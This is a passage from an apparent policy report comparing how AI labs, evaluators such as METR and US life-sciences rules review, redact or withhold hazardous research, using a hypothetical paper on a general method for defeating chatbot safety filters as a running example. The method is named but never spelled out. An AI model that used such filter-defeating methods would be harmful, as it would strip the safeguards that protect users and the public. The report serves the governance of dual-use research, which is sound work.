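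Conjecture justified its short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has an independent 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. It is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. That is too strong at 99% reliability, and all three reliability rates are assumptions. The case for small groups depends little on the exact rates. At 95% reliability, the chance that five people all keep the secrets is 77%.

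Anyone who deliberately breaks Conjecture's policy, including senior leaders, loses their job immediately. The company promised to treat mistakes more leniently, especially in the first months, so that people would report them quickly. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret can see the reasoning behind the decision.

If Leahy is the suspect, the next person in a written line of succession, identified only as Gabe, judges the case. Conjecture might also bring in outside reviewers, but it did not commit to this. Gabe would be in the awkward position of investigating the head of the company, and the policy does not explain how anyone would remove a chief executive found guilty. Still, naming a judge in advance is better than looking for one during a scandal.

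Under Conjecture's policy, staff should by default share secret and private information by talking, and keep it out of writing where they can. This probably prevents some leaks, but it makes the policy hard to check afterwards, because anyone who later asked why a project had stayed secret would find few records. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. One reader asked for a public update after six months, but noted that Conjecture might struggle to give one without leaking something.

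### MIRI's closed default

MIRI had adopted a broader secrecy policy four years earlier. In a 2018 post written with colleagues, Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI had already checked some of its work for hazards. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a board member, recalling that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, involved no practical engineering.

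The main argument for the new policy was that nobody can tell early on which theoretical ideas will help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a computer's calculations, which makes the results more trustworthy but no faster to compute. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. The dangers of an insight like that might not become clear for years, so MIRI wanted to be free to delay release for a very long time.

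Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. Researchers at MIRI reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out. They said they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a lengthy process. If this is right, keeping research private by default produces work that an open default would have prevented, a benefit that is missed when papers are assessed one at a time. But the evidence is thin, consisting of reports from MIRI's own researchers, including Soares, with no figures on what the retreats produced.

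MIRI also had reasons for not publishing that had little to do with hazards. It thought that writing up half-formed ideas took time away from research and did little to help outsiders. Soares compared such write-ups to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which became far more useful to other scientists once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations. Outsiders therefore could not assume that anyone at MIRI thought an unpublished result was dangerous.

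MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers and raising money would be harder, and the institute would get less feedback from people elsewhere. Soares said these drawbacks had kept the institute from adopting the policy years earlier, but had become bearable now that funding was less of a constraint and outreach was less of a priority.

Soares did not specify any reviewers, appeals or penalties. A MIRI supporter of the policy later described it as fairly relaxed, saying that researchers could publish without any bureaucracy if everyone on the project thought the work should obviously be public. The supporter also expected many people to call results obviously safe too quickly, because the field rewards publication.

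Evan Hubinger, one of the outsiders Conjecture later proposed, obtained an exception for a whole research agenda. When Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, they agreed that this work would stay public by default, and Hubinger promised to keep checking results for possible harm before releasing them. A colleague who welcomed the arrangement warned against accepting secrets lightly, writing that people who hold them can find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all because they fear letting something slip.

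In December 2020 Soares reported that the research push behind the policy had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2023 MIRI had put policy work and public communication ahead of research. Ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly, so this doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But if the technical details stayed inside the institute, other researchers lost the chance to learn why the approach had not worked, a drawback MIRI did not include in its 2018 list.

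### Anthropic's private criteria

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described its procedure for reviewing research papers but not the standards it applies. In 2023 a reader asked how it decided what to publish, and pointed out that safety research can also make AI more capable. A Stanford laboratory had just released Hyena, a network design meant to handle much longer texts with less computation. The team credited interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and cited work by Anthropic researchers among its inspirations.

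Anthropic replied that it considered no area of research automatically safe to publish. It judged every release case by case, weighing the expected benefit for safety against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. It declined to discuss in detail what it regarded as safe to publish because it thought doing so would be irresponsible.

The reply left out who carried out the formal review, who made the final decision, and how often the review changed anything. The only risk it mentioned was faster AI progress. Anthropic may well have considered ordinary misuse too, but a reader could not tell whether the filter paper would have counted as a difficult case.

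There is a reasonable argument for keeping criteria private, though it applies much more to details than to general categories. A detailed list of the results that a leading company considers dangerous would show attackers and rivals where to look, and authors could word their papers to stay just below a published threshold. General categories reveal much less. Conjecture published its list of presumed hazards, and reading that faster training code is hazardous does not teach anyone how to write it.

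Private criteria also keep honest researchers from predicting which projects will have problems in review. A sensible compromise would be to publish the categories and the procedure, but show the exact thresholds only to outside reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. Anthropic has tried something similar with the redactions in its safety reports.

### Redacting safety reports

A company that issues a safety report has promised to publish something about its models' risks, whereas it can usually choose not to publish a research paper. But the people who edit a safety report face much the same problem as a hazard reviewer.

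Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other companies already create.

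Anthropic may redact material to comply with the law, to protect its intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, or for other reasons. It must disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. The table of contents of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, includes an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". That entry alone does not show whether the appendix was redacted to protect public safety or intellectual property.

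An outsider must sometimes look behind the redactions. Anthropic has to commission an external review when two conditions hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.
- The redactions prevent readers of the public version from judging whether they agree with its conclusions.

The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They publish their opinion on whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance and whether any redaction concerns a point on which they disagree with the company. A reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the reviewer.

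Compulsory outside review of highly capable models is a serious check, but Anthropic decides which models count as highly capable. For other models, outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it. At least 200 employees also see the full report and could object if the public version were misleading, although they would be objecting to their own employer.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has already done reviews of this kind. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), it supplied a version that included five passages withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR says that in one such review it gave its opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. These reviews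 are good evidence that an outsider can check a redaction without making the redacted text public. A company could treat papers the same way. For example, it could show the code withheld from the filter paper to an outside expert, who would publish a view on whether the company was right to withhold it.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI publishes test results and the reasoning behind its major releases, but it may redact or summarize them "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The clause does not require OpenAI to mark its redactions, explain them or show them to an outsider, and it does not specify who decides what to redact.

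The framework is clearer about releasing models. A Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. That document keeps these arrangements and adds rules on model reports, but it contains no procedure for reviewing research papers.

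The best-known accounts of review at Google and Google DeepMind come from journalists rather than from a published policy. They describe a "sensitive topics" check and a six-month embargo.

### Evaluators with other people's secrets

Organizations that test AI models have an additional problem, because much of the sensitive information they hold belongs to the companies whose models they test. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR warns its staff that even confirming they do not have access to a model can reveal information.

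Much of METR's policy resembles Conjecture's, including the small groups and lists of who may know what, but its purpose is to protect AI developers' confidential information. METR eventually publishes much of its own methodology, and it does not describe a separate check on whether its papers could help someone cause harm.

METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, investigates each one, and publicly credits staff within the organization who handle confidentiality carefully. A hazard reviewer could usefully keep a similar log, which would let managers see where the same mistake recurs and let an auditor count the entries.

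Companies that METR evaluates have sometimes had a say in what it publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions that METR previously had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. METR had more freedom in the 2026 exercise, but a company could still withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

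METR's report on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, contains such redactions. Lucas Sato of METR listed the missing material: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. According to Sato, the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. That is plausible for material of this kind. The list gives readers more information than most redacted documents provide, but they still cannot check the claim themselves.

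### The policies side by side

The table compares the rules for research at Conjecture, MIRI and Anthropic with the rules for safety reports at Anthropic and OpenAI. "Not stated" means that the organization's announcement does not specify a rule, though the organization may well have an internal one.

| | Conjecture, research (2022) | MIRI, research (2018) | Anthropic, research (2023) | Anthropic, Risk Reports (2026) | OpenAI, safety disclosures (2025) |
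|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any project that might advance AI capabilities | Most results | Every release, with formal review for hard cases | Every Risk Report | Disclosures about major releases |
| Default | Closed | Closed | Case by case | Open, with redactions | Open, with redactions |
| Reviewers | Project leader and coordinator, then trusted outsiders | Not stated | Not stated | Staff experts, and outsiders in some cases | Not stated for redactions |
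| Final decision | All project members and a strong majority of the outsiders | Not stated | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Not stated for redactions |
| Appeal | None against a member's refusal to publish | Not stated | Not stated | Staff can report breaches of the policy | Staff can raise concerns about breaches |
| Penalty | Dismissal for deliberate leaks | Not stated | Not stated | Corrective action for confirmed breaches | Corrective action for confirmed breaches |

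Conjecture penalizes people who reveal too much, but not those who keep a harmless project secret for years. A researcher who is unsure will therefore tend to choose secrecy, even if the company would be better off with more openness.

### Conflicts of interest and appeals

At Conjecture, Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has a central role in deciding what to disclose or release. This is practical because the chief executive can see all of the company's work and has the authority to settle disputes. But the same person also has to protect the company's income and reputation.

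The conflict of interest is especially hard to see when safety and profit favour the same decision. A method for training networks faster is hazardous by Conjecture's definition, but a company would also want to hide it from competitors, so even an honest coordinator might easily believe it was too dangerous to publish. The conflict is more obvious when a paper is merely embarrassing. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), for example, reported accusations that OpenAI had censored economic research. Nonprofits can have conflicts of interest too. MIRI's secrecy made it harder for donors to judge its work, as Soares acknowledged, and METR needs companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

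None of the policies in the table lets a researcher whose paper is withheld appeal to anyone outside the organization. Staff complaint procedures are the nearest substitute. OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy, which protects employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient is a board member. Anthropic (2026) also introduced a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches.

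These procedures exist mainly to deal with broken rules. If a committee followed every rule and still made a bad decision about the filter paper, the authors would have no breach to report. They would need something like the fresh committee in Navaie's scheme.

A company can argue that outside appeals let more people see hazardous material. By Conjecture's arithmetic, showing a secret to two more people who are each 95% reliable reduces the chance of keeping it by about 10%. That could be too much added risk for instructions on making a pathogen more dangerous. It seems acceptable for most papers, particularly if the outsiders can judge the case without seeing the working code. Conjecture was willing to consult outsiders before publishing, when the likely effect was to stop a release. Letting authors consult the same outsiders about a refusal would add little risk.

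### Rules on paper and rules in use

A published policy proves that an organization wrote a rule, but not that anyone followed it. Conjecture's document cannot show how many projects became secret, whether the outside approvers ever voted, or whether anyone lost their job.

Vague rules are hard to check even with full access to a company's records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies often promised only to "consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who made final decisions or could veto them. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having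 a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without giving details.

A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, so clearer rules are evidently possible. But Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments appeared in a document, and they caution that actual practice may differ. A careful company with a short policy would score badly. Because the policies address the risks of models, a low score is also only weak evidence about how a company reviews its research papers.

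Companies can also change their rules. Five versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect between February and July 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the first broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A later version strengthened outside review by letting the trust request it and approve the reviewers. Anthropic keeps its old versions online with a record of the changes, so outsiders can at least see what it has dropped. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in the industry seemed to have weakened without clear justification.

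Reports of failure are better evidence of compliance because they make it more believable that somebody was checking. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses under the first version of its policy, although it chose what to disclose. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days late and had run some evaluations without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Under the current version, the company also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. That review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

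A California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Because the fines depend on what a company commits to in its framework, companies have a reason to leave out any firm promise about how they review research papers.

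## Dual-use review in the life sciences and its use for machine learning

Biologists work under public rules with specific duties and penalties, and AI companies have mostly avoided writing similar rules for their papers. In the United States, the biology rules apply mainly to federally funded research. They grew partly out of worries about what journals were publishing, but most of the checking now happens before a project starts.

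### What counts as research of concern

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and Australian researchers reported an engineered mousepox virus that defeated a vaccine. Two years later, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, named seven "experiments of concern" that it thought needed review. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005, and the board wrote its own version of the list. Berns (2014), in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, gives the board's seven categories, which cover research that might:

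- make a biological agent or toxin more harmful
- weaken immunity or a vaccine without a medical or agricultural reason
- help an agent resist treatment or escape detection
- make an agent hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread
- change which species or tissues it infects
- make a population more susceptible to it
- create a new pathogen or bring back an extinct one

The board also defined dual-use research of concern (DURC), a much smaller class than dual-use research. A project qualifies if people can reasonably anticipate that its results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences". The word "directly" excludes much dual-use research, such as a study of how flu viruses attach to cells, which might contribute to a weapon after years of further work. Instructions for making a deadly strain spread more easily could qualify because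 they could be useful to an attacker at once.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, assessed the definition after nine years on the board. They credited it with keeping whole fields, such as cancer research, out of special review. But they found it hard to apply to the remaining work, because judging what somebody can "reasonably anticipate" requires a risk assessment that most scientists, reviewers and editors cannot make.

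### The H5N1 papers

The board was relatively obscure until 2011, when the government asked for its advice on two unpublished manuscripts about H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects. Two teams had produced viruses that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research, by making only a few changes to the virus's proteins. The worry was that anyone with basic laboratory skills could use this information to start a pandemic. Imperiale and Casadevall suspect that the board did not know what a problematic paper would look like until it saw these two.

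The board first recommended that the journals publish both papers without certain details, including the genetic sequences, and that only people with a certifiable need to know receive them.

Somebody then had to decide who should get the details. A laboratory that monitored poultry for dangerous strains, for example, would have had a good claim to them, since it could have looked for the same mutations. But one team had worked in the Netherlands, and the journal handling the other paper was international. Berns reports that no authority was both able and willing to make that decision. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, American law also made redaction unfeasible.

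After the teams revised their manuscripts, the board reviewed them again and this time recommended publication. *Science* and *Nature* published the papers in 2012 with the scientific details intact.

Nobody carried out the redaction, so the case cannot show whether it would have made anyone safer. It is much better evidence that redaction requires a working system of managed access. Without one, removing the mutations would have kept them from surveillance laboratories as well as from attackers. The board recommended redaction before anyone had arranged such a system.

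### Publish or classify

The legal obstacle was National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. Under this directive, scientists may freely publish the results of fundamental research unless the government classifies them. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that no intermediate restriction is available unless export controls apply. Classifying the H5N1 work was impractical because the scientists had done it in an unclassified setting.

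NSDD-189 is an instruction to the government, so it does not stop authors and journals from agreeing to withhold information. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a paper on a botulinum toxin that appeared to resist every available antiserum. The journal published the paper without the toxin's genetic sequence, which it promised to keep confidential until an antidote existed.

Other scientists later found that existing antisera did neutralize the toxin, so the paper was much less hazardous than the journal had feared. Withholding the sequence had made this error harder to find, because outsiders could not check the result. It also kept them from starting on a countermeasure. Imperiale and Casadevall still regard the decision as responsible, given what the journal knew. That seems fair, but a journal in this position should at least arrange for one independent laboratory to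 test the claim.

Journals also have limited power. Berns points out that authors can take a manuscript from one journal to the next until one publishes it unchanged. Imperiale and Casadevall add that authors can post it on a preprint server or pay a disreputable journal to print it. They wanted a national board to help editors with such decisions, but none existed when they wrote.

### Moving review to the start of a project

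After the H5N1 controversy, the government required the funding agency to decide in advance whether a project was dual-use research of concern (DURC). A funder has leverage that an editor lacks because it can set conditions before the researchers have results to publish.

The review system has four parts. The lead investigator judges whether the project is of concern, and a committee at the university or institute checks that judgement. The funder then decides whether to pay for the work, and a risk mitigation plan sets out the precautions. Under the 2014 version of the policy, institutions had to ask whether a federally funded project involved both any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and any of seven types of experiment (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*).

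Gillum and colleagues also surveyed American biosafety staff in 2024. Of the 407 who answered a question about whether their workplace did research covered by the DURC policy, 126 said yes, 231 said no, and 50 did not know. Several respondents may work at the same institution, so these figures do not show what share of institutions do such research. Still, it is worrying that one in eight did not know, since biosafety staff are the people most likely to be asked about it.

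A new policy in May 2024 sorted research into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern (DURC). Category 2, which had the highest priority, was research that could make any pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. According to COGR, an association of American research institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, planned to write conditions into each award. NIH also planned to require reports once a year for Category 1 projects and twice a year for Category 2.

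### American rules since 2025

In May 2025 an executive order called for that policy's replacement and suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. The order's deadlines passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026.

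The new policy keeps seven outcomes very similar to the advisory board's categories. Under the DURC rules, these outcomes led to a review. Now the government will not fund research that seeks one of them, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the research could have serious consequences for society. The test no longer depends on anyone misapplying the results, so it also covers laboratory accidents.

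Suppose a university team wants to study how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets the definition. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts analyse the risks and benefits before applying for funding. If an agency is interested, they add a full assessment and a mitigation plan, and a new national review body has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The agency then decides. If the experiment unexpectedly turns into prohibited research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-sciences funding.

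The mitigation plan now has a narrower purpose, which is to ensure that no prohibited research happens. The government specifies that it is not a plan for carrying out such research safely. The plan may include cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and a warning to the journal before a paper's submission.

The policy has few firm requirements for publication. Journals "should consider" setting up special review procedures. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any conditions their funder placed on releasing information. Such conditions could provide some of the middle ground that NSDD-189 leaves out, but the policy does not mention the directive, so it is unclear how far an agency could go in imposing them.

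Much of the new system did not yet exist in late November 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline fell on November 17, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of regulatory changes, still listed NIH's guidance as pending. Projects that NIH had already flagged stay paused until the guidance is issued and the review body is operating, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

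Critics have focused on the policy's wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese republication of a news report, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter controls, who thought the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the prohibited categories are so broad that they would impede infectious disease research.

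### Where computational biology fits

Computer models may now provide some of the most useful information for an attacker. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) explains that biological AI models can increasingly predict which mutations would let a virus infect a new host, something that once required experiments on animals. American policy has never required a review of such work when it is done entirely on a computer.

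| | 2024 policy | May 2025 order and NIH's interim rules | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous experiments | Special review and conditions on funding | Funding ended or suspended | No federal funding |
| Purely computational work | Voluntary review recommended for models that directly enable the design of dangerous agents | Not mentioned in NIH's definition | Not prohibited, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" |
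| Position in late November 2026 | Replaced | Suspension still in force | Issued, but NIH guidance pending |

The 2026 policy applies once a team proposes to make an organism it designed on a computer. It drops the voluntary review that the 2024 policy recommended for design work alone. Instead, the White House will set up a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to draw a clear line between high-risk research and purely technical studies. The line is easy to apply, but the policy doesn't cover a model that predicts how a virus could escape immunity, even if publishing the model would help an attacker more than publishing a single experiment.

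Private funders have the same gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, organizes a group of research funders who have pledged to check proposals for biological risks. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) lists computational research and information hazards among the things they might review. But the first question in NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* is whether a project is entirely computational. If it is, NTI tells funders that the rules for such work are "still under development" and that they should use other guidelines in the meantime. The guidance also excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to physical organisms, for which NTI promises a separate framework.

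For laboratory projects, NTI's guidance is stricter about publication than the federal policy. Under the guidance, funders should ask whether the researchers have a plan that identifies sensitive data, specifies who must approve its release, and reduces any information hazard. If there is no plan, the funder should help write one. None of this advice depends on biology, so a funder of AI research could adopt it almost unchanged.

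### Which parts carry over to machine learning

The hypothetical filter paper, with its general method for defeating chatbots' safety filters, shows where DURC review fits AI research and where it doesn't.

A reviewer under the 2014 policy could start from a list of 15 agents. Machine learning has no such list, and one would be hard to write because the same network design can be used to translate novels or write malicious software. The policy's seven types of experiment apply to machine learning a little better. Defeating a safety filter resembles defeating a vaccine, and a method that works on several companies' filters resembles an agent with a wide host range. But security researchers routinely get past filters and detectors, often to improve them, so a category like this would send many harmless papers to review unless it also set a minimum level of harm.

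Lists have critics within biology too. Imperiale and Casadevall compare relying on them to searching under a lamppost, and note that hardly any experts foresaw the danger of the Zika virus. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) concede that lists of pathogens set clear rules that are easy to follow, but argue that they give a false sense of security and miss new threats. The American government dropped its list in 2026, and vagueness immediately became a main complaint. AI research has never had such a list, and a version of the policy for AI would probably attract the same complaint.

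The "directly misapplied" test also excludes fewer papers in AI than in the life sciences. An attacker who reads a virology paper still has to do a lot of skilled laboratory work, whereas someone could paste the filter paper's working inputs into a chatbot the same afternoon. If "directly" means "without much further work", most papers that come with attack code would qualify. Reviewers would then have to rely on the definition's other requirement, that the threat be significant and have broad consequences.

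Self-assessment transfers easily to machine learning, and the 2026 policy adds a feature that AI companies could copy with little effort. Each year the national review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declared their work was not of concern. If reviewers at the filter team's company reread even a small random sample of the papers the screener had cleared, they could roughly estimate how many hazardous ones it had missed.

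The committee is harder for an AI company to reproduce. Many biology institutions employ safety specialists. Gillum and colleagues found that institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to conduct research covered by the DURC policy, though perhaps only because institutions doing risky work hire more staff. A new DURC committee can draw on these specialists, who already inspect laboratories and know the researchers. An AI company would usually have to build that expertise from nothing.

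A federal agency reviewing a proposal can refuse to fund it and does not profit from the result. At an AI company, the funder also employs the team and owns whatever they discover. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain dangerous organisms, including in privately funded laboratories, but a team that wants to attack a safety filter needs only a computer, not a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that, apart from that program, federal rules generally do not cover privately funded research, so biology has part of the same problem.

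A laboratory's mitigation plan can rely partly on locked doors and on the difficulty of growing and transporting a virus. Code is easy to copy and nobody can recall it once it is released, so precautions for AI research have to take effect before then. Berns described the journal as often the last filter for dangerous biology, but AI researchers routinely post preprints before peer review, which leaves journals little to do and means the organization's own check may be the final one.

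An AI company is in a stronger position on redaction than the H5N1 advisers were. It owns the code and the working inputs, can run its own system for vetting requests, and is not prevented by NSDD-189 from publishing part of a result. The company would face the H5N1 advisers' problem if the filter paper had co-authors at universities in three countries, each with its own copy of the code. The co-authors would need to agree on who handles requests before they submit the paper.

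### Proposals for biological AI models

The most developed attempts to adapt DURC review deal with AI models trained on biological data, for which the old categories still make sense. Under most of these proposals, reviewers would assess the model rather than the paper about it, though developers often release both together.

Pannu and colleagues used the categories of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to identify AI capabilities that would raise the same concerns. For a DURC category that covers experiments making a pathogen more transmissible, for example, the matching "capability of concern" is designing such a pathogen. They wanted evaluators to test models for these capabilities before deployment, starting with those that could contribute to a pandemic. When they wrote in 2025, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the listed examples, the design of viral variants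 that evade immunity.

Hanke and colleagues would begin the review before the developers train the model. A review would start if the model can reasonably be expected to have a capability of concern, or if the developers plan to train it on sensitive data, meaning anything above the lowest of the five data levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues. Reviewers would assess risks and benefits separately, combine the results, and recommend proportionate precautions, such as removing some of the training data or limiting access to the finished model.

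At a university, the lead researcher would flag the project, and funders would also look for the triggers in grant applications. A company would use an ethics board. The process would be voluntary at first. If it proved effective and practical, it would become compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

Hanke and colleagues argue that developers of biological models should assume they will succeed, just as DURC policy asked biologists to consider the likely outcome of an experiment before trying it. They answer the objection that nobody knows what a model can do until it exists by noting that many biological models have a stated purpose. EVEScape, for instance, was built to predict which viral mutations escape the immune system. Assuming success is a good rule for AI research more widely. The filter team, for example, could have asked at the outset what would follow if its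 method worked.

The reply is less convincing for broad "foundation" models, which have many possible uses, and Hanke and colleagues ask only that their developers consider the question carefully. The data trigger helps here because it depends less on judgement, but it can miss a model whose users add dangerous data later. If the developers release the weights, others can train the model further on viral sequences, which Hanke and colleagues acknowledge improves performance on tasks relevant to misuse. A review before training would therefore need to cover both the training data and how the developers plan to release the model.

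Another objection is that review causes delay. Most biological models pose no substantial risk, and Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction to need a full review. They also argue that precautions are less burdensome at the design stage than after training, when developers are under pressure to publish. Few developers now take any. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5%. That is low even if most of the models are harmless, but it does not show how many of the dangerous ones lack safeguards.

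Other bodies have made similar but less detailed recommendations. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, designed their risk index for finished tools, but they want developers and funders to apply it before a project starts. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, encourages researchers to seek independent advice on risky computational work, but has published little about how it enforces this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites interviews with 130 people in universities, government, industry and policy, 74% of whom wanted clearer standards.

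Imperiale and Casadevall suggested starting instead by asking whether the scientific question is important enough to justify the risk. Making a wild virus more transmissible could be justified if public health officials need to know whether it threatens people, but giving HIV new ways to spread would answer no medically important question. They acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that nobody can measure the value of research while it is under way. NTI's guidance has a more practical version, in which funders ask whether a safer method would produce the same or similar knowledge.

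Hanke and colleagues do not claim that their scheme would work equally well for general-purpose AI. A chatbot can become good at planning a biological attack during training without its developers intending it. Reviewers who looked at the project beforehand would have no stated aim of this kind to judge, so the main checks have to be testing the trained model and building safeguards into it.

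## Review of AI research at universities

A university biologist must submit a project that might be dual-use research of concern (DURC) to a committee, but universities usually have no equivalent committee for plans to build risky AI models. They do have ethics boards, such as American institutional review boards (IRBs), but these protect research participants, and much AI research has no participants.

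### What an American ethics board may consider

The Common Rule governs federally funded research on people in the United States. Under its approval criteria, listed in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, a review board weighs the risks to participants against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. But the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as one of the risks.

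The knowledge a study might produce can therefore count in its favour but not against it. A board member who thinks a study would teach fraudsters something useful is supposed to disregard that risk. The regulation's example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, which suggests one good reason for the exclusion. Without the exclusion, a board could block a study of prison sentences because its members disliked the laws that might follow.

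Suppose a doctoral student downloads several million public forum posts in which people argue about politics, and trains a model to write replies that change readers' minds. The student tests the replies on a second model that predicts how people would react, so no person reads them. The student then publishes a paper explaining the method, along with the trained model. Political propagandists and romance scammers could use that model.

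The board would first ask whether the project is research on human subjects. It may well decide that it isn't, because the student never interacts with anyone and the posts are public. If the board decided that the posts contained identifiable private information, the project could still qualify for an exemption. The list of federal categories published by Fresno State, a Californian university, includes one for existing information that is publicly available. Even if the project reached a full review, the board could discuss the privacy of the people who wrote the posts, but not the scammer's future victims. The paper could appear online without anyone at the university having considered whether it was dangerous.

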